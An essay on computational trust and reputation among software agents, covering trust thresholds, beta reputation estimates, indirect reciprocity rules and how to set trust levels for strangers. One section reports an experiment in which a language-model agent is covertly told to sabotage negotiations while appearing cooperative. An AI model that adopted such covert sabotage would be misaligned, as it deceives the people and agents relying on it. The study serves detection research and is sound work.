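# Reputation and trust among artificial agents: how to judge an agent with little or no evidence

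## The observer's problem: relying on an agent one does not know

Computational trust is the study of how an artificial agent should decide how much to rely on another. An agent here is a program that pursues a task with some independence. In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) gave one of the first formal accounts of trust, which he wanted to be simple enough to build into such programs. He saw trust as a means of coping with the freedom of others, because an agent that cannot control its partners needs to judge what they will do. Marsh also noticed that researchers usually assumed their agents were cooperative and trustworthy, and he thought neither assumption would hold outside the laboratory.

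The agents now in question are language-model agents, which consist of a large language model (a system trained to predict text) together with instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The model's output determines the next step, and the surrounding program carries it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four options for an agent with work to hand out. It can do the work itself, or pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, an agent it already trusts, or a new agent it has never worked with.

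That last option is getting easier to take. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) traces the development of the tools for it. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computing through ordinary web requests. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, adds registries of agents' identities and reputations. ERC-8183 followed in February 2026 with a standard form of escrow, which holds the client's money until an evaluator releases or refunds it. Two agents can use these tools to do business even if their owners have never heard of each other.

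### The threshold

Take a buyer's agent that needs a file of customer records cleaned. It finds a supplier agent that offers the service, and it knows nothing about that supplier. If the supplier does the job properly, the buyer gains 10. If the supplier botches it, the buyer loses 40, because bad records spread through its accounts before anyone notices. If the buyer's agent keeps the job to itself, nothing changes and the result is 0. (The case is invented, and the unit of money does not matter.)

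If the supplier succeeds with probability *p*, delegating brings the buyer 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40 on average. This is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.8. At *p* = 0.7, the buyer loses 5 on average, even though success is more than twice as likely as failure.

With a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the same steps give the general rule:

rely on the other agent if *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the *trust threshold*. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman (1982) stated the rule in terms of a bet. Placing trust is worthwhile when the odds of winning, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed *L*/*G*. The buyer's agent therefore needs odds better than 4 to 1.

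Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold where it was. Changing one of them can move it a long way:

| Circumstances | Gain | Loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case as given | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| The clean file is worth twice as much | 20 | 40 | 0.67 |
| The buyer keeps a backup, so a botched job costs only the fee | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| The records go straight into a tax filing | 10 | 190 | 0.95 |

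The backup helps the buyer's agent more than extensive research into the supplier would. This is why Tomašev and colleagues emphasize reversibility. They want stricter safeguards on a delegated task whose effects nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, than on drafting an email.

Coleman's rule holds for a risk-neutral agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, add a personal threshold of risk acceptance, so two observers with the same estimate and the same stakes may decide differently. A buyer with only 40 in its account, for example, has good reason to require an estimate above 0.8.

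### Trust, reputation and evidence

The buyer's agent is the *observer*, which must decide how far to rely on another agent, and the supplier agent is the *target*. The observer's *trust* is its own estimate of how likely the target is to do what the observer relies on it to do, together with its readiness to act on that estimate. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) calls the estimate "reliability trust" and the readiness to act "decision trust". The estimate is a matter of degree, but Castelfranchi and Falcone stress that the decision is yes or no. With a threshold of 0.8, the observer would rely on a target it rates at 0.81 but not on one it rates at 0.79, even though the two estimates are almost the same.

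Trust also has a scope. The buyer's agent might, without inconsistency, put its trust in the supplier at 0.95 for cleaning records and 0.5 for negotiating a contract.

*Reputation* is an assessment of the target, based on its past conduct, that circulates among several observers, such as an average rating of 4.6 stars from forty earlier buyers. It can influence trust without determining it. Jøsang gives the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation." A buyer's agent could reasonably say this to a badly rated supplier that has returned twenty clean files, because the agent has private knowledge that the market lacks.

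Those twenty files are *direct evidence*, which covers the outcomes of the observer's own dealings with the target and any choices it saw the target make. If another buyer's agent says the supplier once lost half a file, that is a *report*, and the agent giving it is a *witness*. A *proxy* is a sign used in place of evidence about conduct, such as the company that operates the supplier, the language model it runs on, or a certificate. In *Reputation assessment*, Taylor, Barakat and colleagues describe how observers can learn from such visible traits before any dealings. For example, a taxi with a large luggage space probably does airport runs.

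An observer's estimate before it has any evidence is its *prior*, which has a value and a strength. The buyer's agent might start at 0.6 and raise that figure a lot after five good jobs if its prior is weak, but barely change it after fifty if its prior is strong. The beta estimate, the usual formula for such updating, expresses strength as a number of imagined earlier jobs. *Default trust* is the level of trust that the observer gives to a target about which it has no evidence. If the buyer's agent starts every unknown supplier at 0.6, its default trust is 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so no unknown supplier gets the job.

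Some economists, including Oliver Williamson, argue that commercial dealings can be analysed with probability, utility and risk alone, without the word "trust". Castelfranchi and Falcone agree if trust means only a number, but reply that the grounds behind the number matter for what the observer does next. Suppose the buyer's agent rates the supplier at 0.6. If it doubts the supplier's competence, a smaller job or clearer instructions may help. If it suspects the supplier will take the fee and skimp on the work, clearer instructions are useless and escrow is the better remedy. The threshold formula gives the same answer in both cases, so the observer cannot use it to choose a remedy.

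### Why the observer has to assume something

A buyer's agent that knows nothing about a supplier must still either delegate or refuse, and each choice makes sense only for certain values of *p*. An agent that refuses every unknown supplier behaves exactly like one that has measured strangers and found that they succeed less than 80% of the time. An agent that assumes trust also acts as if it knew a probability. Yet an observer may be able to say only that *p* lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.95. The rule then doesn't settle the choice, but the agent must still place the order or withhold it.

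The case above sets the value of refusing at 0, but refusing can also bring a loss. Jøsang gives the example of someone who is asked in a fire drill to climb down from a third-floor window on an old, worn rope, and sensibly declines. In a real fire, with the rope as the only way out, the same person uses it. The rope is no more reliable than before, but staying put has become dangerous. If refusing brings the observer a loss of *d*, which delegating avoids even when the job fails, the threshold drops to (*L* − *d*) / (*G* + *L*). Suppose the buyer has left a deposit of 15 with the marketplace where it found the supplier, and forfeits it only if it places no order by Friday. The threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the default trust of 0.6, which was too low before, is now enough for the buyer to order from a stranger.

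Deadlines also rule out waiting for better information. Coleman retells the story of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon and asked for £200,000 within half an hour. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without the money, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager arranged the payment in minutes, without a contract or any paperwork. The caller was prominent in his trade, so he was not a complete unknown, but any further inquiry would have amounted to a refusal. Coleman says that the bank's gain, the shipowner's future business, was hard to calculate. If it was worth £10,000 (a figure chosen here only to show the scale), the manager needed to be more than 95% sure of repayment.

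When there is time, the observer can check. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that Coleman's model ends when one party declines to trust, whereas a real principal can pay to monitor instead. Suppose a perfect check shows, before any harm is done, whether this particular job will succeed. If *p* is below 0.8, the buyer's agent would refuse without the check, so the check lets it delegate the jobs that would succeed and is worth 10*p*. If *p* is above 0.8, the buyer's agent would delegate anyway, so the check prevents the failures and is worth 40(1 − *p*). The check is worth the most at *p* = 0.8, where both formulas give 8. At *p* = 0.95 it is worth 2.

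So in this case a check that costs 9 wastes money whatever the buyer's agent thinks of the supplier. Real checks are also imperfect, and their cost depends heavily on the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a machine can check, with open-ended research, where the delegating agent must either pay for laborious oversight or find someone it can trust.

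James's second and more serious complaint is that Coleman's rule covers how the observer should use the probability *p*, but not where *p* comes from.

### Three games

Part of the answer lies in what the target stands to gain by behaving badly. Researchers study this with a few very simple games.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

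The *donation game* models a single favour, in which a donor may pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Let *c* be 1 and *b* be 3. If two players each decide whether to donate to the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma: mutual help leaves each with 2, mutual refusal leaves each with 0, and a lone helper loses 1 while the other gains 3. But the donor and recipient may never meet again, in which case any reward for the donor must come from a third party who has learned of the favour. Helping those who have a record of helping others is called *indirect reciprocity*.

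In the *trust game*, which James takes from the economist David Kreps, one player decides whether to trust the other, who, if trusted, decides whether to honour that trust or abuse it. In a single round, the second player gains by abusing it. The first player can foresee this and declines to trust, so they miss a deal that would have suited both. The buyer's agent is in the first player's position whenever the supplier can profit by skimping.

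Marsh was wary of relying on such games. He wrote that the prisoner's dilemma sets two enemies against each other with no real communication, while trust often serves to avoid confrontation. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that an agent needs trust even in a partner that shares its goal completely, since the partner may still fail. The games model temptation well but leave out incompetence, and the buyer's *p* has to account for both.

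### What a reputation can do

Kreps's solution to the trust game is reputation. If the players are likely enough to meet again, the second player can profit from being known as trustworthy, which gives the first player a reason to trust. A reputation can inform observers about how the target is likely to act, and it can also deter the target from acting badly. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) treat the information as the basic idea of a rating system and the incentive as a natural side effect. Dellarocas (2003), in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*, gives both equal weight. Shared feedback helps a firm assess a supplier it has never used, and it pressures suppliers to keep their contracts.

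Reputation's informational and deterrent effects can occur separately. A buyer's agent can learn what to expect from a supplier with a long record of sloppy work, even if that supplier is doing its best and no threat would improve it. Deterrence can also work before any record exists. A new supplier with no ratings may take great care over its first jobs because later buyers will see how they went, so an observer has some reason to rely on it despite having no record to judge it by.

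In the data from eBay's early years that Dellarocas cites, 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once in five months. A seller therefore had little to fear from the buyer it cheated, and the restraint on cheating had to come from other buyers who would read the rating. Buyers rated only about half of their purchases, and 99.1% of their comments were positive. The ratings may have kept sellers honest, or disappointed buyers may have stayed silent. In either case, comments that are nearly all positive do little to help a newcomer tell one seller from another.

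Deterrence depends on how much the target loses when it loses its reputation. Suppose the supplier earns 3 on each honest job, could take 12 by cheating on the present one, and expects ten more jobs after it. Honest work earns it 33 in total. If cheating would end its business, it would get only 12 by cheating, so it stays honest. But if it can return under a new name after missing only two jobs, cheating earns it 12 plus 3 on each of the other eight, or 36, and the prospect of losing its reputation no longer deters it.

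Gatta and colleagues build a full theoretical model of this choice, in which an agent weighs the future income that its reputation attracts against a single profitable betrayal followed by a fresh start. The deterrent is weaker when new identities are cheap, as they often are on a public blockchain. The model also complicates the reading of ratings, because a better and longer record brings an agent more business and therefore more to steal. A supplier's forty flawless small jobs give the buyer's agent real evidence about small jobs, but much weaker evidence about the first large one. People also dispute whether a language-model agent can carry a reputation at all, since its operator can swap the model behind the name.

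## Turning observed choices into an estimate

James's complaint was that Coleman's rule leaves open where *p* comes from. The simplest source is a count of what the target has done so far. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a formula for this that researchers still use as a baseline. If the observer has seen *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, its estimate is

*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

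With no evidence the formula gives 0.5, which is too low for the buyer's agent to hand over its customer records. It can still start with files for which it keeps a backup, because the threshold for those is only 0.33. Each such job adds an outcome to the count:

| Good jobs | Bad jobs | Estimate | Compared with the threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | below |
| 3 | 0 | 0.800 | equal |
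| 4 | 0 | 0.833 | above |
| 4 | 1 | 0.714 | below |
| 7 | 1 | 0.800 | equal |
| 8 | 1 | 0.818 | above |

Three good jobs bring the estimate exactly to the threshold of 0.8, where delegating gains nothing on average, so the buyer's agent needs a fourth. If the fifth job then goes wrong, the agent needs four more good ones to get back above the threshold. The estimate exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*) only when (*r* + 1) / (*s* + 1) exceeds *L* / *G*, which is 4 here, so each failure takes four successes to offset. If a botched job cost 190 instead of 40, each failure would take nineteen.

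The added 1 and 2 come from what the observer assumes at the start. Jøsang and Ismail's observer begins by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the probability of each value is proportional to *p*^*r*(1 − *p*)^*s*. This is a beta distribution, and its average is the formula above. The effect is the same as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure. Without them, a single good job would put the supplier at 100%. (Other starting assumptions lead to other added numbers.)

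An outcome can count as partly good and partly bad. If the supplier returns a file with most of the errors fixed, the buyer's agent can add 0.7 to *r* and 0.3 to *s*. Jøsang and Ismail also let the total added depend on the value of the deal, so that a run of trivial sales can't dominate the rating.

### The same estimate from 5 outcomes and from 500

Suppose one supplier has done three good jobs and no bad ones, while another has done 399 good and 99 bad. Adding one imagined good job and one imagined bad job to each record gives both suppliers an estimate of 0.8, but the first estimate is based on 5 outcomes and the second on 500.

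The newcomer's true success rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.40 and 0.99, while the veteran's has the same probability of lying between 0.76 and 0.83. Taylor and colleagues describe how a trust model named TRAVOS measures confidence as the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen distance of the estimate. If that distance is 0.1, confidence is 42% for the newcomer and almost 100% for the veteran.

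For a single job, a risk-neutral buyer can treat the newcomer and the veteran alike, because the average profit depends only on the estimate, which is 0.8 for both. But the difference between them matters a lot for what the buyer's agent should do next. One botched job lowers the newcomer's estimate to 0.67 but the veteran's only to 0.798. Further trials are also worth much more with the newcomer. If the buyer's agent could find out the newcomer's exact success rate, it would keep the supplier if the rate was above 0.8 and drop it otherwise. That would earn about 3.3 per job on average, while the same knowledge about the veteran would earn less than 0.4. An observer that stores only the number 0.8 can't tell these cases apart, so it needs to store *r* and *s*.

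### The assumption of fixed behaviour

The formula is correct only if the supplier has one fixed probability of success and each job is an independent draw from it. The order of the outcomes then doesn't matter. Suppose the supplier does twenty good jobs, then its operator replaces the underlying model and it botches the next four. Its estimated probability of success is 21/26, or 0.808, so a buyer following the rule would still delegate. A supplier that botched its first four jobs and then did twenty good ones would have the same estimate, though most buyers would much prefer it.

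Taylor and colleagues recommend simple counting only for stable environments. Babashov and Gini, in *Theoretical and Empirical Evidence for Trust in Embodied Agents*, simulated a counting rule that gives more weight to evidence about physically similar agents. When dealings were sparse and some agents' reliability changed midway, trust could stay too high for a while. Babashov and Gini suggest requiring a minimum amount of evidence before delegating any high-stakes task. Jøsang and Ismail instead give old outcomes less weight than new ones.

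Discounting by age can discard useful evidence, however. Taylor and colleagues point out that an old job done in the same circumstances may be more relevant than a recent one in different circumstances. For example, a supplier's work on customer records last year may be better evidence for the present order than its translation of a poem yesterday.

### Judging a choice before counting it

The buyer's agent can score a cleaned file by checking it against the order. Other choices are harder to score. Suppose the supplier, A, refuses to lend computing time to agent B, which has cheated others by taking advance payments and delivering nothing. The buyer's agent sees the refusal and has to decide whether it counts against A.

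Under *image scoring*, the refusal does count against A. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave each player in a donation game a score that starts at 0. The score rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses, whoever the recipient is. Each player's strategy is a number *k*, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*.

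In one simulation, Nowak and Sigmund drew 125 random pairs per generation from 100 players, so the same two players rarely met twice. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player had *k* = 0, which means helping anyone whose score isn't negative. Nowak and Sigmund also showed that cooperation can last only if the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score exceeds *c*/*b*. With a cost *c* of 1 and a benefit *b* of 3, donors need to know the score more than a third of the time.

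Under image scoring, A can lose help by refusing B. Suppose A has a score of 0 and follows the *k* = 0 rule. It refuses B, whose score is negative, and its own score drops to −1. Other players with *k* = 0 will now refuse A, so A would have done better to help B. Players that help everyone therefore have an advantage over players that discriminate, and once there are many of them, defectors can exploit them. When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, their populations went through endless cycles of this kind. In simulations where chance plays a smaller part and helping reduces the helper's payoff by more than a very small amount, selection eliminates image scoring.

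The *standing* rule avoids the problem by taking the recipient's standing into account. A player loses its good standing if it refuses to help someone in good standing, but not if it refuses someone in bad standing, because that refusal is justified. A's standing therefore doesn't change when it refuses B.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation going when reputations can only be good or bad. A rule for assigning reputations specifies good or bad for each of the eight combinations of the actor's reputation, the other party's reputation and the act, so there are 256 such rules. A rule for acting specifies whether to help or refuse for each of the four pairs of reputations, so there are 16. Ohtsuki and Iwasa singled out eight of the 4,096 ways to combine them, now known as the *leading eight*. According to Murase and Hilbe (2023),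 in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, these achieve full cooperation when errors are rare enough.

Versions of standing are among the eight. If A starts with a good reputation, the verdicts are as follows:

| What A does | Image scoring | Standing | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps an honest agent | score rises | good | good |
| Refuses an honest agent | score falls | bad | bad |
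| Refuses the cheat B | score falls | good | good under all eight |
| Helps the cheat B | score rises | good | good under four, bad under four |

The eight also disagree about some acts by agents whose own reputation is already bad.

The choice of rule can decide whether the observer trusts A. Say the buyer's agent has seen A make nine choices: seven times it helped, and twice it refused a known cheat. If both refusals count as bad, the estimate is 8/11, or 0.73. If the buyer's agent leaves them out, it is 8/9, or 0.89, and if it counts them as good, it is 10/11, or 0.91. With a threshold of 0.8, A fails the test under image scoring and passes otherwise. (These numbers are about A's good faith towards others. They don't show whether A is any good at cleaning records.)

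Better judgment requires more information, though. To excuse A's refusal, the buyer's agent has to know that B is a cheat, which means knowing whether B's own victims deserved what they got. An observer that has only seen A turn B away can't distinguish a principled refusal from a selfish one. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this the punishment dilemma. In his model, when observers keep their judgments of reputation private, discriminating agents end up with reputations close to those of agents that never help, so observers punish the wrong agents. When reputations are public, Pires finds that artificial agents should discriminate, because helping everyone encourages the humans around them to defect. So if A had helped B, there would be a case for counting that against A.

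### A target that wants a good record

A supplier may know that buyers are tracking its conduct, and behave accordingly. Game theorists model this by assuming that the buyer doesn't know which type of supplier it faces. The supplier may be *committed*, meaning it always does honest work however much it could gain by skimping, or *strategic*, meaning it does whatever pays best.

Suppose the buyers start with a belief of 0.05 that a supplier is committed, and think that a strategic supplier would do an honest job half the time. After an honest job, Bayes' rule tells them to divide their belief by the probability they had given to honest work. That probability was 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525, so their belief rises to 0.095. Further honest jobs raise it as follows:

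| Honest jobs seen | Belief that the supplier is committed | Probability that the next job is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

After five honest jobs, the buyers are willing to rely on the supplier. A strategic supplier can work this out and may do five honest jobs for that reason. David Kreps and Robert Wilson analysed this kind of imitation in 1982, using a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the store enjoys price wars, an ordinary store has reason to fight early competitors so that later ones stay away. Towards the end, it has less to gain from its reputation and stops fighting.

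In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine put a limit on how long a patient player has to wait for such a reputation. Suppose buyers are sceptical when they expect honest work with a probability of 0.8 or less. If they then see honest work, they divide their belief that the supplier is committed to it by the probability they had given it, so the belief grows by a factor of at least 1.25. A belief that starts at 0.05 can grow this much at most thirteen times without exceeding 1. A supplier that always does honest work will therefore face sceptical buyers at most thirteen times, however badly they think strategic suppliers behave. If the belief starts at 0.01, the limit is twenty.

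This makes imitation worthwhile for a supplier with a long enough future. The earlier supplier could earn 3 on each honest job or 12 from a single betrayal. If it has forty jobs ahead and earns nothing from thirteen sceptical buyers, the other twenty-seven jobs still bring it 81.

The proof assumes that buyers see how the supplier behaves even while they are sceptical. A buyer that refuses to deal sees nothing, so its belief doesn't change, and even a completely honest supplier can never earn its reputation. Small trial jobs avoid this problem but have their own weakness.

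A strategic supplier has even less reason to skimp on a trial job than on an ordinary one, because it would gain less. Suppose the buyers realize that a strategic supplier would never cheat for 12 at this stage. Honest work is then equally likely from both types, so it is no evidence of commitment. After forty honest jobs, the buyers still put the probability that the supplier is committed at 0.05. Now the buyer's agent offers a job on which the supplier could take 60 by cheating, and the supplier expects ten more ordinary jobs after it. Honest work would earn it only 33 in total, so a strategic supplier cheats. The probability of honest work on this job is therefore 0.05, while the beta estimate from the forty earlier jobs is 41/42, or 0.976.

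Neither number deserves much confidence. The figure of 0.05 is the belief that the buyers started with. If they had thought half of all suppliers were committed, it would be 0.5, which is still well below the threshold. The buyer's agent has learned from the record that the supplier can do the work, because an incompetent supplier would probably have botched some of the forty jobs. But it has learned very little about whether the supplier will do the work when 60 is at stake, so escrow would help more than another ten small jobs.

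Fraudsters learned early on to exploit good ratings. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Jøsang and Ismail's weighting by value reduces the problem, but choosing the weights is difficult. If each small job counts for a tenth of a large one, forty of them add 4 to *r*, and the estimate is 0.83. If each counts for a twentieth, the estimate is 0.75. The buyer's decision therefore depends on the weight, which the buyer's agent can't get from the outcomes. The agent has to work out separately how much the supplier stood to gain by cheating each time.

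### An experiment with negotiating language models

Instead of applying the beta rule, which dates from 2002, a language-model agent could read a transcript and write down how far it trusts each participant. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*.

They had five language-model agents negotiate a series of twenty projects, such as a permit scheme for freight depots. Each project had five open issues with four options each. The agents took turns proposing a complete deal for up to fifteen rounds, and a deal passed if four of the five accepted it, counting the proposer. One agent was a saboteur, secretly instructed to prevent any agreement while staying plausible. Its prompt included the advice that voting with the majority when its vote couldn't change the result would make it look cooperative. It therefore had the same reason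 as the strategic supplier above to imitate an honest agent. Every project had at least seven deals that were acceptable to all four honest agents, whose votes were enough to pass a deal without the saboteur.

After each project, every honest agent updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. All scores started at 0.5, and they were the only information that an agent carried over to the next project. Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of updating them:

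- **Beta rule.** The model counts good and bad observations for each participant, and ordinary code computes the score.
- **Rubric.** The model scores each participant on five set measures, such as how often its rejection was decisive in sinking a deal, and combines them.
- **Free-form.** The model chooses its own criteria and writes down a score.

Unlike the original, the beta version adds one unit of evidence per project, however many observations the model reports, and gradually reduces the weight of older evidence. If the first project produces five good observations and one bad one, *r* increases by 0.83 and *s* by 0.17, and the score becomes 0.61. An agent with only good observations reaches 0.82 after four projects and cannot exceed 0.92.

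The counting instructions also deal with the problem of A and B. A rejection doesn't count as bad in itself, since an honest agent may reject a poor offer. It might count as bad if the agent demanded an option, got it, and then rejected it without explanation. Accepting an offer that meets the agent's own stated conditions might count as good.

#### Accuracy

Sarker and colleagues ran six model configurations but focused on two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning turned on. The others either reached agreement almost every time without any trust scores or often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

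The saboteur counted as detected when an honest agent gave it a lower score than every other participant. In the main setting, with two stubborn and two accommodating honest agents, free-form scores worked best for Gemini, with about 98% detection over all twenty projects, but worst for Grok, with 75 to 89%. The rubric worked worst for Gemini, with 74 to 77%, and best for Grok, with 96 to 97%. The beta rule came second for both, with 89 to 96%, so it is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which method suits a given model. It isn't reliable for all models, though, because its detection rate fell to 74 to 82% for Grok without reasoning, where both other methods did better.

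Detecting the saboteur only requires ranking the agents correctly, and the scores themselves were less satisfactory. Under the beta rule, the two main models gave honest agents 0.75 to 0.80 on average and the saboteur 0.42 to 0.51. The models reported plenty of good conduct by honest agents but little bad conduct by the saboteur. An observer with a threshold of 0.8 would have refused to rely on most of the honest agents, and one with a threshold of 0.33 would have relied on the saboteur.

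The free-form scores also show how much an estimate depends on how agents judge conduct before it is counted. With guidance on how to use the scores, Grok's stubborn negotiators gave the saboteur an average of 0.56, while its accommodating ones gave it 0.31. Sarker and colleagues suggest that stubborn agents often read constant rejection as a sign of reliability. Under the beta rule, which uses shared definitions of good and bad conduct, the gap between the two roles was never more than about 0.06.

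#### Effect on agreements

Good estimates alone didn't lead to more agreements. When the agents saw their trust scores but had no instructions for using them, no method raised the agreement rate significantly above that of agents without scores.

Explicit guidance helped Grok. In a second setting, with one stubborn and three accommodating agents, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% without trust scores to 68.5% with guidance and either beta or free-form scores. In the main setting, its largest gain was from 41.5% to 53.5%, with free-form scores. Gemini, which had the most accurate free-form scores, gained less. Its agreement rate rose most in the second setting, from 36.5% to 52.5%, and none of its changes in the main setting was significant.

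To test whether the guidance alone raised agreement, Sarker and colleagues gave agents the same guidance with every score fixed at 0.5, and then with random scores. Neither version raised agreement significantly. They also gave agents the guidance with scores that Grok had formed without it. In the second setting, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the method, so Grok's scores had been good enough but Grok had failed to use them.

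A deal could survive one rejection, so an honest agent that expected the saboteur to reject should have realized that its own vote would decide the outcome. In most failed negotiations, a stubborn agent and the saboteur both rejected an acceptable deal. The stubborn agent usually ranked the saboteur last, correctly, but its private reasoning shows that it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive.

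The buyer's agent has an easier task, because it can decide by applying the threshold rule to its estimate. An agent in a negotiation also has to work out what its estimate of one participant implies for its dealings with the others. The experiment was favourable to the agents in other respects, because there was only one saboteur and every participant kept the same name and role for all twenty projects.

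## Choosing a starting level of trust for a stranger

Using the beta rule, the buyer's agent started the supplier at 0.5, and the negotiating agents that Sarker and colleagues studied also started one another at 0.5. The starting value hardly matters once there is a long record. After 399 good jobs and 99 bad ones, an observer that started at 0.9 with an equally weak prior would have almost the same estimate as one that started at 0.5. But when there is no record, the estimate is just the starting value, so in the buyer's case it decides whether any stranger gets work.

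### Where a starting level can come from

The argument for 0.5, that an observer with no information has no reason to expect success more than failure, depends on dividing the outcomes into two. If the buyer's agent instead distinguishes a clean file, a half-cleaned file and a ruined one, and has no reason to favour any of them, the same reasoning gives a clean file a probability of one third. The beta rule also assumes that all success rates are equally likely. This implies that 80% of unknown suppliers succeed less than 80% of the time, which an observer with no information has no grounds for believing.

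Experience with earlier strangers gives a better-founded figure. If the buyer's agent has given first jobs to fifty unknown suppliers and 43 of the jobs went well, then 0.86 is a reasonable start for the next supplier from the same market. The agent must take care to average over the right group, though. Suppose established suppliers do 90% of the jobs in a market and succeed 95% of the time, while newcomers do the other 10% and succeed 60% of the time. The average job succeeds with a probability of 0.915, which would justify delegating. But a supplier with no record is a newcomer, and its probability is 0.6. (Signs such as the supplier's operator may separate one newcomer from another.)

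Marsh made the starting level a trait of the observer. Each of his agents has a *basic trust*, its general disposition towards anyone it has just met. Good experiences with anyone raise it, and bad ones lower it. His scale runs from −1 to just below +1. A value of 0 may only mean that the agent lacks information, while −1 is complete distrust, which normally follows from a considered judgment of someone the agent knows. Marsh thought it futile to start a stranger at −1, because the agent would then have great trouble working with others. He excluded +1, which would mean blind trust, because blind trust involves no consideration of the other party.

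Marsh also described three dispositions that affect how an agent uses its past dealings with a partner. An *optimist* takes the highest trust value from similar situations in its memory, a *pessimist* takes the lowest, and a *realist* takes the average. These rules require past dealings, so they don't provide a starting level for a stranger, but an observer could apply them to its experience of other partners. Suppose the buyer's agent has used five suppliers, with success rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40. A pessimist would start the sixth at 0.40 and a realist at 0.76, and neither would delegate, while an optimist would start it at 0.95 and delegate.

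The realist's figure is again the population average. The optimist's and pessimist's figures become more extreme as the buyer meets more suppliers, because each new supplier can raise the maximum or lower the minimum but can't bring them closer together. After a thousand suppliers, an optimist would expect the next one to match the best of them. A buyer that a single bad job could ruin may benefit from a pessimist's caution, but it can get the same protection by raising its threshold, which doesn't distort its estimate.

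Sometimes an agent has no experience even with the kind of situation it faces. Marsh suggested that it should then consider its trust in itself, meaning how well its earlier decisions in unfamiliar situations turned out. An agent that has often misjudged such situations would be more cautious in the next one.

### Trust presumed until someone breaks it

In a 2011 article on trust and multi-agent systems, the philosophers Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani drew on Margaret Urban Walker's account of "default trust", which people extend without thinking about it. It is "diffuse" when it isn't directed at anyone in particular. For example, a train passenger doesn't estimate the reliability of the driver or the signaller, and may not think of either until something goes wrong. Buechner and Tavani wanted an account of trust that could cover artificial agents, and they thought Walker's was more promising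 than accounts in which trusting someone means being ready to feel betrayed.

The passenger's expectation is normative, meaning that it concerns what the railway owes its passengers rather than how likely the train is to arrive safely. This helps explain why people who have never calculated any odds still feel wronged when a stranger lets them down. Presumed trust also saves a great deal of effort and lets strangers deal with each other for the first time.

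The objection is that a presumption isn't evidence. The supplier owes the buyer a clean file, but that obligation doesn't show that the supplier can clean one. The passenger's presumption is harmless because railways have inspectors, legal duties and a long history of uneventful journeys. That history is evidence about railways, even if the passenger never thinks about it. A new market of software agents may have nothing comparable, in which case an observer that makes the same presumption is relying on safeguards that don't exist.

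"Until breached" also doesn't specify how serious a breach has to be. An observer will drop many good suppliers if it withdraws its trust after one failure, and will lose a lot of money if it forgives too many. An observer that presumes trust therefore needs both a starting level and a rule for how quickly to withdraw that trust.

### How firmly to hold the starting level

The strength of the prior supplies that rule. Let Beta(*a*, *b*) stand for a prior worth *a* imagined successes and *b* imagined failures. After *r* real successes and *s* real failures, the estimate is

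*p* = (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *r* + *s*).

The beta rule used so far is Beta(1,1). Beta(9,1) and Beta(90,10) both start at 0.9, but they respond very differently to a supplier that fails every time:

| Failures in a row | Beta(9,1) | Beta(90,10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.882 |
| 12 | 0.409 | 0.804 |
| 13 | 0.391 | 0.796 |

The buyer's agent stops delegating after two failures with the weaker prior, having lost 80, and after thirteen with the stronger one, having lost 520.

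The loss is about as large if the supplier is mediocre instead of hopeless. To see why, take the margin

(*a* + *r*) − 0.8(*a* + *b* + *r* + *s*),

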